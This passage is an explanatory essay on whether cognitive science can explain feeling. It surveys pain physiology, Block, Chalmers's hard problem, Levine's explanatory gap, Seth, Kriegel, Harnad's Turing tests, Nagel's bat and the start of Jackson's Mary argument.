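# Can cognitive science explain feeling, or is that a question for philosophy?

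## What does it mean to ask for an account of feeling?

A feeling is any state that there is something it is like to be in. The word ordinarily covers states such as pain and sadness, but here it also covers the look of red, the smell of coffee and the sound of a clarinet. Psychologists and neuroscientists have learned a lot about how people see, remember, decide and move. Philosophers of mind and consciousness scientists have long disagreed about whether that kind of research can also explain why any of this feels like something, and some of them think the question is not one for science at all.

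When someone leans a hand on a hot stove, an onlooker could describe what the person does: they snatch the hand away, swear, run it under the tap and stay clear of the stove for the rest of the evening. A physiologist could describe what the nervous system does. Heat activates nociceptors, the nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Signals travel to the spinal cord along fast A-delta fibers and slower C fibers. Circuits in the spinal cord can pull the arm back on their own, while other cells pass the signal up to the thalamus and the cortex.

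Fast nerve fibers carry a sharp, pricking "first pain" and slower ones carry a "second pain" that arrives later, according to the literature review *The effect of spinal manipulative therapy on experimentally induced pain* (2012).

The movement, the nerve signals and the pain usually occur together, but they can occur separately. *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (2013), a review, notes that heat makes even anesthetized animals withdraw a limb. Nineteenth-century physiologists argued over whether a headless frog feels anything. In the human study *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023), Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues fired a painful laser at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. They gave 60 pulses in a series, recorded the electrical activity of two leg muscles and asked for pain ratings from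 0 to 100. The uninjured people gave mean ratings of about 14 to 16, yet their muscles responded to fewer than 5 percent of the pulses. The injured people gave mean ratings below 5, and slow reflexes alone followed 16 to 21 percent of their pulses.

Six of the injured participants had complete injuries, and none of them felt any pain from the laser. The experiment doesn't clearly show withdrawal without pain, because Franz and colleagues give no separate reflex counts for those six, and they deliberately chose laser strengths that seldom set off reflexes in healthy people. Still, the group with more reflexes felt less pain.

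The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) makes this separation in its official definition, revised in 2020, which describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". According to the notes to the definition, pain should not be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Pain can also occur without any signal from a nociceptor. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) gives the example of an amputated limb that seems to hurt.

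### Feeling, access and function

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls feeling in this broad sense phenomenal consciousness. He concedes that he cannot define it "in any remotely noncircular way". One can do little more than offer rough synonyms, such as "experience", and point to examples.

Block wanted to distinguish feeling from access consciousness, which a person has when information is available to them for report, reasoning and the control of action. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes Block's full definition, which requires only that the information be "poised" for these uses. The person at the stove need not mention the burn, as long as they could. The burn is then conscious in both senses, because it hurts and the person can talk about it and work out that the front burner must still be on.

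Block uses blindsight to show why the difference between feeling and access matters. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people with an area of the visual field where they report seeing nothing, but a few of them, when pressed, can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. These patients cannot use what they guess in reasoning or planning. Several writers had concluded that feeling must make such use possible, since the patients lack both. Block replies that the patients also lack access, which would by itself explain why they lack the ability. He compares the confusion to that of some seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used one word for both heat and temperature. They found source A hotter than source B when they tested by melting paraffin, and B hotter than A when they tested by melting ice.

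Access is defined by its function. The function of a state or process is what it does, described by its causes and effects. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) counts any causal role in producing behavior as a function, whether or not anyone designed the system to play it. Whether feeling is also a function is one of the main disputes.

A neural correlate is brain activity that regularly goes with a given conscious state. Researchers look for correlates of a person's overall level of consciousness (awake, asleep, in a coma) and of particular contents, such as seeing a face. Physicalism is the view that everything, including feeling, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism (2015) also gives a looser wording, on which everything at least "supervenes" on the physical, meaning that the physical facts necessitate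 all the others. Physicalists accept that biological, psychological and social things exist. Their view is about what exists, and it leaves open whether anyone could work out from the facts about nerve fibers why the burn hurts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996, revised 2023) describes the field as the interdisciplinary study of mind and intelligence. It draws on psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, anthropology and philosophy. Philosophy's inclusion makes it harder to assign a question to either philosophy or cognitive science. Psychologists test how people reason and how fast they manipulate mental images. Other researchers build computer models and compare them with human performance, study which sentences speakers accept as grammatical, record from single neurons in animals, scan human brains, examine people who have had strokes,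 or live in other cultures to learn how people there think.

The central hypothesis behind most of this work is that thinking consists of mental representations and computational procedures that operate on them. The encyclopedia's sample questions are all about what people and brains do: why people make the inferences they do, why they show a particular kind of intelligent behavior, and how the brain carries out cognitive tasks. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) write in *Consciousness science* that even consciousness researchers have put more effort into the functions of consciousness than into how it feels, perhaps because functions are easier to study in experiments.

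### The easy problems and the hard problem

Chalmers gave the two kinds of question their usual names, the easy problems and the hard problem. The easy problems include explaining how people discriminate and categorize what they perceive, how the brain integrates information, how people report their own mental states, how they focus attention and control their behavior, and how waking differs from sleep. He calls these problems easy only by comparison, and expects the details to take "a century or two" to work out. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with feeling.

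He bases the division on what it takes to explain something. To explain a function, a scientist specifies a mechanism that performs it. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, they had explained the gene, because a gene is whatever does that job. Someone who accepted this explanation but objected that it didn't show how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

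Suppose neuroscientists explain every step by which the person at the stove detects the heat, pulls away, reports the burn and remembers it. In Chalmers's view, someone could still ask why it hurt without misunderstanding anything, because explaining these functions does not answer that question.

Chalmers does not claim that feeling has no effects. Pain may well help keep people from touching hot stoves. But he would say that a description of how it helps only describes another function, and doesn't explain why there is any pain.

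Chalmers argues that theories of his day explain what the mind does without explaining why experience accompanies it. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because they might bind together separately processed information about one object, such as its color and shape. Chalmers replies that this could explain binding, and perhaps some kinds of memory, but not why binding comes with experience. He objects similarly to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the contents of consciousness are those that a central "blackboard" makes available to the rest of the system. The theory may explain availability, but it leaves open why available information should feel like anything.

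Cleeremans and colleagues report that the idea of a special link between consciousness and oscillations near 40 hertz has since fallen out of favor because the evidence went against it. So experiments can rule out a proposed correlate, whether or not correlates can explain consciousness.

### Tyndall's chasm and the "conditions of consciousness"

Michel (2019), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, traces the question Chalmers asked in 1995 through nineteenth-century physiology. In 1872, the physicist John Tyndall imagined people with senses sharp enough to follow every molecule in the brain. If they found that love always went with a right-handed spiral motion of the molecules and hate with a left-handed one, he argued, they would know which motion accompanied which feeling but be no nearer to knowing why. Tyndall wrote that the chasm between the motions and the feelings would remain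 "intellectually impassable".

Tyndall thought that a sufficiently powerful intellect could deduce the chick from the egg. He used the growth of an animal much as Chalmers uses the gene, as an example of something that mechanism does explain.

Other researchers accepted the chasm and continued their work. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley wrote in 1887 that no exercise of consciousness can explain what consciousness is in itself, and that "sober inquiry" should look instead for the conditions under which it "arises, varies, sinks and lapses". A year earlier, the physiologist Alexandre Herzen had taken the view that nobody can know the essence of consciousness, matter or force, and that science can be asked only for the conditions under which they appear. Framing their question in terms of the "conditions of consciousness" let these men compare conscious and unconscious activity in the nervous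 system while staying out of the argument over how mind and body are related.

Michel argues that researchers now use the term "neural correlates" in the same way. In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch proposed studying visual awareness first and forgetting about subjective feelings for now, since "they may not have a scientific solution".

Earlier writers also drew distinctions like Block's. Thomas Laycock separated "consciousness as feeling" from "consciousness as knowledge" in 1860, and George Henry Lewes made a similar distinction in 1879. This long history makes it unlikely that the puzzle is a by-product of brain scanners or computer models of the mind. It doesn't show that the chasm is real, since a confusion can also last for 150 years.

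### The argument in five steps

The case for giving the question to philosophy combines several claims:

1. Cognitive science explains functions. It accounts for what people and brains do by specifying the mechanisms that do it.
2. Feeling is not a function. A complete account of what a state does would leave open why the state feels as it does, or feels like anything.
3. Feeling cannot be measured. Researchers can record reports, behavior and brain activity, but never the feeling itself.
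4. Evidence never singles out one theory. Supporters of rival theories can fit the same results into each of them, so the theories are tools for prediction and control, and nobody need believe them as descriptions of reality.
5. The question of why anything feels like anything therefore belongs to philosophy.

One can accept some of these steps without accepting them all. Chalmers argues for steps 1 and 2 but draws a different conclusion from them. The University of Edinburgh's handout *What is consciousness?* lists him among philosophers who have argued that the hard problem will never be solved, but in his 1995 paper he promises that with a new, nonreductive kind of explanation "a naturalistic account of consciousness can be given", and he sketches one. Some physicalists reject step 2 because they think that feeling is a function, whatever thought experiments about unfeeling duplicates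 of people may suggest.

Doubts about measuring feeling need not depend on a view of what feeling is. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) describes a field that lacks confidence in its measuring instruments. Someone could share that worry and still believe that feeling is a function, or deny that feeling is a function and still trust a patient's pain ratings.

Michel defends a good part of step 4. He suggests that researchers can keep their theories of consciousness whatever evidence seems to contradict them, and that this is why they have been repeating some of the same disagreements since the nineteenth century. He thinks scientists may have to find a way around this difficulty to make further progress, but he does not conclude that the question should go to philosophers. Someone who regards all scientific theories as tools, including those of physics, could accept step 4 without thinking that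 feeling is a special case.

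## What would make an explanation of feeling satisfying?

Chalmers argues that someone could know every function involved in burning a hand and still ask why the burn hurts. Whether that is a fair complaint against cognitive science depends on what an explanation has to achieve. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) finds that philosophers of mind and philosophers of science have been using different standards for explanation.

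Philosophers of mind such as Joseph Levine, Jaegwon Kim and David Chalmers tend to want an explanation of feeling to entail it, meaning that if the facts in the explanation hold, the feeling must occur. By this standard, a theory explains pain only if an ideal reasoner who knew all the facts in the theory could work out that a burn hurts and see why it must. Philosophers of science mostly want a model that lets researchers predict how something will behave in new conditions and control what it does.

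A theory could meet one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose doctors could tell from a brain scan exactly how much a burn hurt, and could reduce the pain by any amount they chose. They would have explained a great deal about pain by the second standard, but they might not have explained why it hurts at all, as the first requires.

### Understanding and the sense of understanding

McKilliam writes that a friend's four-year-old daughter asked why snowflakes have six sides. The answer has to do with the shape of the water molecule, in which the two hydrogen atoms sit at an angle instead of directly opposite each other. This means nothing to a four-year-old, who might be happier to hear that "ice spren", little elf-like creatures with snowflake factories in the clouds, really like the number six.

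A false explanation can satisfy people who would be baffled by the true one. People once felt sure, for example, that demonic possession explained mental illness. The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks the sense of understanding does more harm than good, because confirmation bias and hindsight bias contribute so much to it. Other philosophers of science, including Stephen Grimm and Peter Lipton, reply that the feeling has often been a useful guide. But they agree with Trout that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to succeed.

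Philosophers of science value understanding as an achievement, which Henk de Regt calls "pragmatic understanding". Someone has it when they can use a theory to predict and manipulate the thing it describes. An accurate model is not quite enough, because it may be too complicated for anyone to use. That is partly why scientists so often work with simplified models.

McKilliam thinks it is too quick to conclude that philosophers of mind have simply mistaken a pleasant feeling for an explanation. Levine and Kim can grant that the four-year-old doesn't follow the chemistry of snowflakes, because they ask only that an explanation be understandable in principle to a reasoner with unlimited abilities. The child doesn't understand because of what she doesn't know yet, whereas the worry about pain is that even the ideal reasoner couldn't make sense of an explanation of it.

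### How molecules explain boiling

In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine (1993) uses boiling water to show what a successful explanation looks like. The molecules in a pan of water move at different speeds. Some of the fast ones near the surface have enough energy to escape the forces that hold the liquid together, so the water evaporates. The escaping molecules exert vapor pressure, which rises as the water gets hotter and the molecules speed up. When vapor pressure equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface. At sea level this happens at 212°F (100°C).

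Levine claims that, given a full enough version of this explanation, nobody could conceive of H2O failing to boil at that temperature if the rest of chemistry stayed the same. We can still imagine some other substance that looks and behaves like water, but we can't imagine the molecules doing all this without the water boiling.

On this view, an explanation has two stages. First, we work out the causal role of the thing to be explained, meaning what causes it and what it does. Second, we find out by experiment what plays that role. Levine holds that the fact to be explained should then follow from the facts that explain it.

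Getting it to follow takes more work than the story suggests. The language of chemistry includes "kinetic energy" and "attractive forces", but someone also has to connect these terms with the everyday words "water" and "boiling". In *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, Seeger reconstructs the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. At a certain kinetic energy, H2O molecules behave in a certain way.
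2. That kinetic energy is 100°C, and that behavior is boiling.
3. So H2O boils at 100°C. Similar reasoning shows that it freezes at 0°C and is liquid at room temperature.
4. Water is whatever substance around here does all these things.
5. So H2O is water, and water boils at 100°C.

The second line contains what philosophers call bridge principles, which connect one vocabulary with another. If they are true just because of what the words mean, an ideal reasoner could deduce the boiling from the chemistry without further evidence. Ansgar Beckermann thinks they often are. For example, if the molecules of a substance can roll freely over one another, the substance will take the shape of its container.

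Seeger is less sure about some of Beckermann's other examples, such as the principle that an object is transparent if light rays pass through it. Anyone who knows the word "transparent" knows that one can see through transparent things. But people arguably had to find out that this happens because light passes through them.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that meanings can do this. They think scientists accept that water is H2O because it lets them explain facts they otherwise couldn't, such as why heating water makes it boil. Levine later took much the same view, writing in 1998 that the identity of water with H2O is "not the conclusion of any derivation".

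This concession makes it harder to say what is special about pain. If chemists can use "water is H2O" as a premise because it is so useful, it seems neuroscientists could use "pain is such-and-such brain activity" the same way and deduce that the person at the stove is in pain. Levine replies that the second identity is "gappy", meaning that one can still sensibly ask for an explanation of it. Someone who knows how H2O molecules behave has no question left about how a mass of them could be liquid or boil, but could know how the brain activity works and still wonder how it could be a pain.

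As Seeger points out, no physicalist will accept this difference just because Levine asserts it. Seeger suggests that it comes from our concepts, because people can explain what they mean by "water" by describing what water does, but can't do the same for the way pain feels. If so, Levine still needs some of the conceptual analysis he tried to do without.

### What the same explanation of pain would need

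Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) first described the explanatory gap, the apparent failure of physical or functional facts to show why a state feels as it does. Levine compared the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibers with the claim that heat is the motion of molecules. Philosophers use "C-fiber firing" as a stand-in for whatever activity turns out to go with pain. Actual C-fiber firing would be a poor candidate, since an amputated limb can seem to hurt.

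The two stages work well for much of what people want to know about pain. Damage to the body usually causes pain, and pain makes people pull away, cry out and look after the injury. Neuroscientists can look for the mechanism behind this, and Levine sees no reason why they shouldn't find it.

But Levine thinks the concept of pain includes how pain feels as well as this causal role. People identify water by properties such as being liquid at room temperature, which chemists can then explain. They identify the feeling of pain by the feeling itself, so neuroscientists have no further description to work from. To explain pain as fully as chemists explain boiling, neuroscientists would need either a definition of hurting in terms of what it does, or a bridge principle from brain activity to hurting that needs no further explanation. Without either, it seems possible to imagine all the brain activity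 without any pain, an idea that philosophers have developed into thought experiments about "zombies".

Unlike Chalmers, Levine does not conclude that physicalism is false. Being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible, so for all we know pain just is the firing of C-fibers, though we would still not understand how it could be.

The newsletter *Figs in Winter* objects that the hard problem confuses two questions: what is happening when someone has an experience, which science can answer, and what the experience is like, which we can find out only by having it. We certainly shouldn't expect a theory of pain to make us feel pain, but I don't think this settles Levine's question.

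A person who gets burned on a stove knows exactly what the burn feels like, but still can't see why the brain activity that occurs during the burn should go with that feeling instead of another one, or none.

### Does biology meet this standard?

A doctor can explain a rash by pointing to a new medicine, without deducing the rash from the laws of physics. The doctor knows that the rash appeared after the patient took the medicine and will probably clear up if the patient stops. McKilliam cites Taylor (2015), Miracchi (2017) and Klein and Barron (2020) as arguing that explanations in biology and the mind sciences are often like this. Such explanations identify what makes a difference to what, and often come nowhere near entailing what they explain. If that is good enough elsewhere, there seems to be no fundamental reason why feeling can't be explained in the same way.

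Klein and Barron (2020), in *How experimental neuroscientists can fix the hard problem of consciousness*, start from the interventionist theory of explanation, on which explaining something means showing how it would change if something else changed. For a physicalist, they say, solving the hard problem means explaining why brain activity is related to experience in one particular way instead of another. They want experimenters to develop "second-order interventions", which act on that relationship. If an ordinary experiment found that increasing some brain activity makes a burn hurt more, a second-order intervention would change how much more it hurts for the same increase. Researchers would also look for generalizations that hold under many such changes, and Klein and Barron expect that safe ways for people to intervene on their own brains will be important.

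In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne make a related suggestion, that researchers move from looking for the neural correlates of consciousness to looking for its "difference makers". The change matters because brain activity can accompany a feeling without affecting it.

McKilliam accepts that feeling is uniquely hard to explain only if an explanation must entail what it explains, but thinks that dropping this requirement sidesteps the hard problem without removing it. Biologists may rarely deduce anything from physics, but the facts they study still seem to follow from the underlying mechanisms, while the facts about feeling do not seem to. McKilliam says that this "still seems a bit weird", however we define explanation.

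Seeger defends Levine in a similar way. Levine only needs such deductions to be possible in principle, so it doesn't matter that scientists seldom give them. Levine also thinks physicalists must accept that they are possible. That is more doubtful, because everything could be physical even if we couldn't explain it all in physical terms.

The appeal to biology weakens the case against cognitive science, because critics can't fault a theory of pain for failing a test that they don't apply to a theory of rashes. But they can still ask why pain, unlike a rash, seems not to follow from the physical facts even in principle. McKilliam would rather researchers worried about whether they can even predict and control feeling, given how little they agree about how to detect it.

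### Seth's "real problem" and the example of life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has built a research program around the second standard. In a talk reported in Technology Networks' *Beast Machines and Hallucination Networks*, he said that the "real problem" is how mechanisms in the brain and body can "explain, predict and control properties of consciousness", and he placed it between the easy problems and the hard problem. SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth's theory of consciousness* (2021), a summary of Seth's book *Being You*, distinguishes the real problem of why a particular experience has the character it has from the hard problem of why experience exists at all.

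A burn hurts in two waves partly because A-delta fibers carry signals faster than C fibers. This explains something about the feeling, not just about the movement of the arm. Chalmers could reply that it explains the timing of the two pains without explaining why either feels like something.

Seth hopes that enough explanations of this kind will "dissolve" the hard problem, so that nobody needs to solve it. In The Montreal Review's *Anil Seth on the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he compares it with the problem of life. Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could not account for living things. According to Seth, the problem faded because biologists stopped treating life as "one big scary mystery", studied its various properties, and found principles that let them explain, predict and control them in physical and chemical terms.

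The philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier used the same comparison against Chalmers, and Patricia and Paul Churchland had used similar ones involving heat and light. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), replies that the vitalists were puzzled by functions. They wanted to know how a merely physical system could reproduce, adapt and organize itself. Lord Kelvin, for example, thought that living creatures could directly apply forces to particles in their own bodies to move as they wanted. Once biologists had found the mechanisms behind such abilities, nothing was left to explain. Chalmers says vitalists never asked why these functions are "accompanied by life".

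He makes a similar point about heat. Physicists can explain how heat spreads and why it makes metal expand. They leave out only what it feels like to be hot, and they could reasonably put that off until someone had a theory of experience, but a theory of experience has to explain it.

Chalmers may be too confident about the history of vitalism. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that the analogy with vitalism has merit. Garrett's earlier paper, *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew* (2003), discusses Grew's 1701 argument that life itself is incorporeal and that the atoms making up a body are not the proper subject for it. Grew seems to have been puzzled by more than how bodies perform their functions. He would be a weaker counterexample if his idea of life already included feeling, since Chalmers explicitly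 leaves consciousness aside when he says that life posed no hard problem.

Even if the problem of life had matched the problem of feeling perfectly, its history would show only that a problem of this kind can fade. Seth himself calls his approach a "gambit". Biologists could give up the idea of life as something beyond what living things do because they had no independent reason to believe in it. Chalmers thinks we have such a reason to believe in feeling, because we have experiences and don't merely infer them from what people do.

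### Can a correlation be left unexplained?

In *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, Kriegel finds it unscientific to decide that certain brain activity goes with pain and that there is nothing more to say. When two things regularly occur together, scientists normally want to know why. Even Leibniz gave a reason why mind and body match, which was that God had arranged it at the beginning of time.

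The obvious reason is not always the right one. Kriegel's example is Tucson, Arizona, which he says has the largest concentration of people with asthma in the United States, even though its dry air is meant to be good for them. The air doesn't give them asthma. They move there because they have it. Kriegel sets out six ways to explain why a feeling and its neural correlate go together, and matches each with a view of the mind:

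| Possible explanation | View that fits it |
|---|---|
| Brain activity causes the feeling | Naturalistic dualism, on which feeling is something extra that laws of nature tie to the brain |
| The feeling causes the brain activity | Some other forms of dualism |
| A third thing causes both | Some quantum theories of consciousness |
| The feeling is nothing over and above the brain activity | Physicalism |
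| The brain activity ultimately consists of feeling | Some forms of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental |
| A third thing makes up both | Some forms of Russellian monism, on which the basic properties of the world are neither mental nor physical |

The philosopher John Searle, whom *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* quotes, thinks science can work through the problem in three stages. Researchers find a correlate of consciousness, test whether producing it produces consciousness and shutting it down stops consciousness, and then look for a theory of why these causes have these effects. The second-stage tests could rule out coincidence, but they would not distinguish naturalistic dualism from physicalism, since switching on the right brain activity should bring on pain whether the activity causes the pain or is the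 pain.

Kriegel considers two other ways to tell these views apart. One is timing. Causes normally come before their effects, whereas a body of H2O doesn't exist before the water it makes up. Researchers can time brain activity with instruments, but they have to rely on introspection to time a feeling. To correct for any delay in introspection, they would need to know whether the conscious act of introspecting is a brain state or an effect of one, which is the point in dispute.

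The other way is to look for intermediate steps. A series of chemical reactions connects striking a match with the flame, but nothing similar connects being H2O with being water. So finding steps between brain activity and pain would suggest that one causes the other. But Chalmers regards experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like the basic properties of particles, and fundamental laws have no mechanism beneath them. He therefore predicts, as the physicalist does, that researchers will find no intermediate steps, so finding none would not decide between their views.

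Basic physics can include brute facts, which have no further explanation. Nobody expects a mechanism to explain the value of the gravitational constant, for example. Levine thinks that physicalists can't treat the link between brain activity and pain the same way, because on their view brute facts belong in basic physics, not psychology. A physicalist who called that link a basic law would be very close to Chalmers's position.

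Physicalists can say instead that the pain and the brain activity are the same thing, so there is no link to explain. It makes little sense to ask why something is itself. Papineau (2011) argues that there seems to be a gap only because we intuitively believe dualism is true. If he is right, a physicalist could accept the identity and still find it unsatisfying, and this dissatisfaction would not count against the identity.

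The identity would still need support, and the usual argument is that one thing is simpler than two. Kriegel doubts that this makes physicalism more likely to be true. Biologists have good reason to prefer the hypothesis that humans and monkeys inherited their tailbones from a common ancestor, since one origin is more probable than two separate ones. But that argument favors fewer events of the same kind, whereas physicalists want fewer kinds of thing, and it is much less clear why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable.

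Kriegel has some doubts about his own argument, and allows that the lack of a decisive experiment may be a failure of imagination. If no such experiment is possible, neuroscientists could find the exact correlate of every pain and still have no scientific grounds for choosing between physicalism and naturalistic dualism.

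## Why might a complete account of what we do leave feeling out?

Like Chalmers, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that a full account of how someone pulls a hand off a stove wouldn't explain why the burn hurts. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), he talks about doing and feeling instead of "consciousness", because people use that word both for having information and for feeling something.

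Doing covers everything people and animals are able to do, from pulling away from a fire to recognizing an apple and talking about it. It also covers what their neurons do. Harnad counts thought as a kind of feeling. Someone who says "I've lost a pound" may mean money or weight, and he holds that it feels different to mean one or the other. Judith Economos, who commented on the essay, swears that wondering whether it will rain next Thursday feels like nothing at all. Harnad's main argument survives even if she is right, since pain is enough to raise the problem. It goes roughly like this:

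1. Cognitive scientists explain what we can do by finding the mechanism that lets us do it.
2. Once they have found the mechanisms behind everything we can do, they will have explained all our behavior and the brain activity that produces it.
3. Feeling could contribute something more only if it were a force in its own right, like gravity or electromagnetism. Nobody has found such a force, despite generations of experiments on mind over matter.
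4. So feeling has no causal work left to do in the explanation, which would be just as good if we felt nothing.
5. But we do feel, and the explanation can't show how or why.

Harnad argues against the natural view that we need pain to make us take a hand out of a fire. He says a mechanism could detect the damage, withdraw the hand, avoid fires from then on and even complain about the burn without feeling anything.

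His conclusion is only about explanation. He has no doubt that the brain somehow causes feeling, and he counts himself a physicalist.

### From letters to neurons

Harnad takes his idea of a complete explanation from the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing imagined judges exchanging written messages with a person and a machine. If the judges couldn't tell which was which, he argued, they would have no grounds for saying that only the person could think. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) extends this into a series of tests. To pass, a machine has to keep up the performance for a lifetime.

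| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of what people do, such as playing chess (the small "t" stands for "toy") |
| T2 | Everything a human pen pal can do in writing |
| T3 | Everything people can do with their bodies in the world, as well as in writing |
| T4 | The internal workings of the brain too |
| T5 | Every physical detail, down to the molecules |

John Searle's "Chinese room" is a well-known objection to relying on T2. Searle imagines that a computer program can pass the test in Chinese and that he follows the program by hand. He would write perfect Chinese letters without understanding them, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. Harnad accepts this argument but points out that it applies only to a machine that does nothing but compute, because nobody can take the place of a robot's cameras and motors the way Searle takes the place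 of a computer.

In *Minds, Brains and Turing*, Harnad (2012) says Searle would know that he didn't understand Chinese because it feels like something to understand a language, and he would notice that he lacked the feeling. The philosopher William Robinson gives a simpler answer in *133 Comments and Responses on: Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011). Suppose a note in Chinese tells Searle to press a green button if he ever wants a hamburger. He could write back a polite thank-you and still not press the button when he was starving. His failure to press it would show that he didn't understand, whatever he felt.

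Harnad agrees that this is a reason to prefer T3, which requires the machine to connect its words to the things they refer to. He also doubted that a computer alone could pass T2, because a pen pal might enclose a photo and ask about it. Computers can now describe photos quite well, but a camera has to turn the scene into data first, and Harnad counts a computer with sensors as more than a computer.

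Harnad thinks T3 is the right target for cognitive science. Some details of the brain must matter for having a mind and others must be irrelevant, but we can't tell which, and we don't scan our friends' brains before deciding that they have minds. In his thought experiment, you learn that nine people you have been friends with for forty years are artificial. Three match people only in what they do, three also have working copies of human brains in synthetic materials, and three are made of ordinary biological molecules. Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expects most people to say none.

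Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, sees a conflict in Harnad's position. Harnad had claimed that no behavioral test gives even probable grounds for crediting something with thought. If so, it is hard to see why a harder behavioral test should help. By 2011 Harnad had softened his view, writing that other people almost certainly feel, and that it would be nearly as safe to guess that a robot feels if it could do everything we do for a lifetime.

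That guess doesn't solve his problem. Whether the robot feels is a question about other minds. Even if we somehow learned that it feels, we would still have an explanation only of what it does. Moving up to T4 would just add an explanation of what its brain does.

### Does pain have a job?

Krisztian Gabris, a commentator on Harnad's 2011 essay, suggests that pain evolved as motivation. Complex creatures make mistakes, and a creature that ignored its warning signals might leave a hand in the fire. Pain gives it a more pressing reason to move. Harnad replies that nobody needs motivation to grow limbs, keep a heart beating or dilate a pupil. Natural selection favors the animal that withdraws its hand, so a disposition to withdraw would be enough, and he can't see why the animal should have to feel like withdrawing first.

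This reply treats pain as an extra step between the damage and the movement. But pain might already be one of the steps in the mechanism, perhaps the state that interrupts whatever the animal is doing and keeps its attention on the wound. In that case, removing the pain would remove part of the mechanism, and the hand might well stay in the fire.

The lack of a special force also doesn't show that pain has no effects. Hearts pump blood, even though there is no special force of pumping. Harnad could reply that we can see how ordinary physical forces add up to pumping, but not how they add up to hurting. That seems right, but it is Levine's explanatory gap again. The claim that there is no causal room for feeling adds less to Levine's point than Harnad suggests.

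Two other commentators try to show how feeling could fit into the mechanism. Shimon Edelman proposes that feelings are discriminations. Psychologists can measure the smallest difference between two reds that a person can detect, and Edelman wants to identify the experience of red with the path brain activity takes through a space of possible states whose structure reflects such differences. Asking why this should feel like anything would then be like asking a physicist why electrons have charge. Harnad replies that telling two reds apart is something we do, and that a simple device could do it without feeling. Like Levine, he would allow unexplained facts only in basic physics.

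The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks the problem arises from confusing the quality of a state, such as redness, with our awareness of being in it. In some experiments, people respond to a color shown too briefly for them to notice. Rosenthal takes this to mean that a state can have the quality of red without being conscious, and that it becomes conscious when the person is aware of being in it. Harnad thinks an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, and that the brain in these experiments only detects red, as a sensor could. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because Rosenthal and Harnad expect the same responses. Rosenthal's theory would explain a great deal if awareness of a state were enough to make it felt, but Harnad wants him to explain why it would be enough.

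### The bat's point of view

Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion without saying that feeling has no effects. In fact, Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, accepts that conscious states cause behavior. He denies only that their causal role is all there is to them, since we could ascribe the same role to automata that experienced nothing. His argument runs:

1. If an animal is conscious, there is something it is like to be that animal.
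2. Only a creature with a similar point of view can fully understand what it is like.
3. Scientists make a physical account more objective by making it depend less on any particular point of view.
4. So the more objective their account of an experience becomes, the further it gets from what the experience is like, and we have no idea how a physical account could include this.

Nagel asks what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, which is unlike anything we do. You can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but then you are only imagining what it would be like for you to behave like a bat.

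Nagel thinks people are similar enough that they can often take up one another's point of view, so he doesn't regard experiences as completely private. He also doesn't object to reduction in general. A Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning as well as any physicist, because lightning is more than the way it looks to us. Physicists can leave out what it is like to hear a sound, much as Chalmers says they can leave out what it is like to be hot, but a theory of experience has to include what the experience is like.

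Nagel says it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He calls physicalism "a position we cannot understand", because we don't know how it could be true. Being told that an experience is a brain process doesn't help much unless we have some theory of how the two descriptions could refer to the same thing.

Readers disagree about where Nagel stands on physicalism. Tümkaya (2021) cites some who take him to argue against it and others who think he gradually turned against it, and quotes his 1965 remark that physicalism "repels me although I am persuaded of its truth". Nagel (1998) hopes that people will one day look at a working brain and truly understand that this is what tasting chocolate looks like from outside.

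Part of the difficulty is the word "subjective". *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism* (Sundström, 2002) identifies three meanings of it in Nagel's work: that there is something it is like to have any experience, that a very different creature couldn't understand what it is like, and that nobody can observe an experience from outside. Nagel's example of the bat illustrates the second meaning, but the puzzle arises even for burns we have felt ourselves.

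### What Mary didn't know

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist, Mary, to argue for a stronger claim, that physicalism is false. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, watching lectures on a black-and-white television. In Edmonds's (2025) version, in *Thought experiment 9*, even her food is dyed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets the story in a future when scientists have discovered all the physical facts, and Mary learns them all. She then leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

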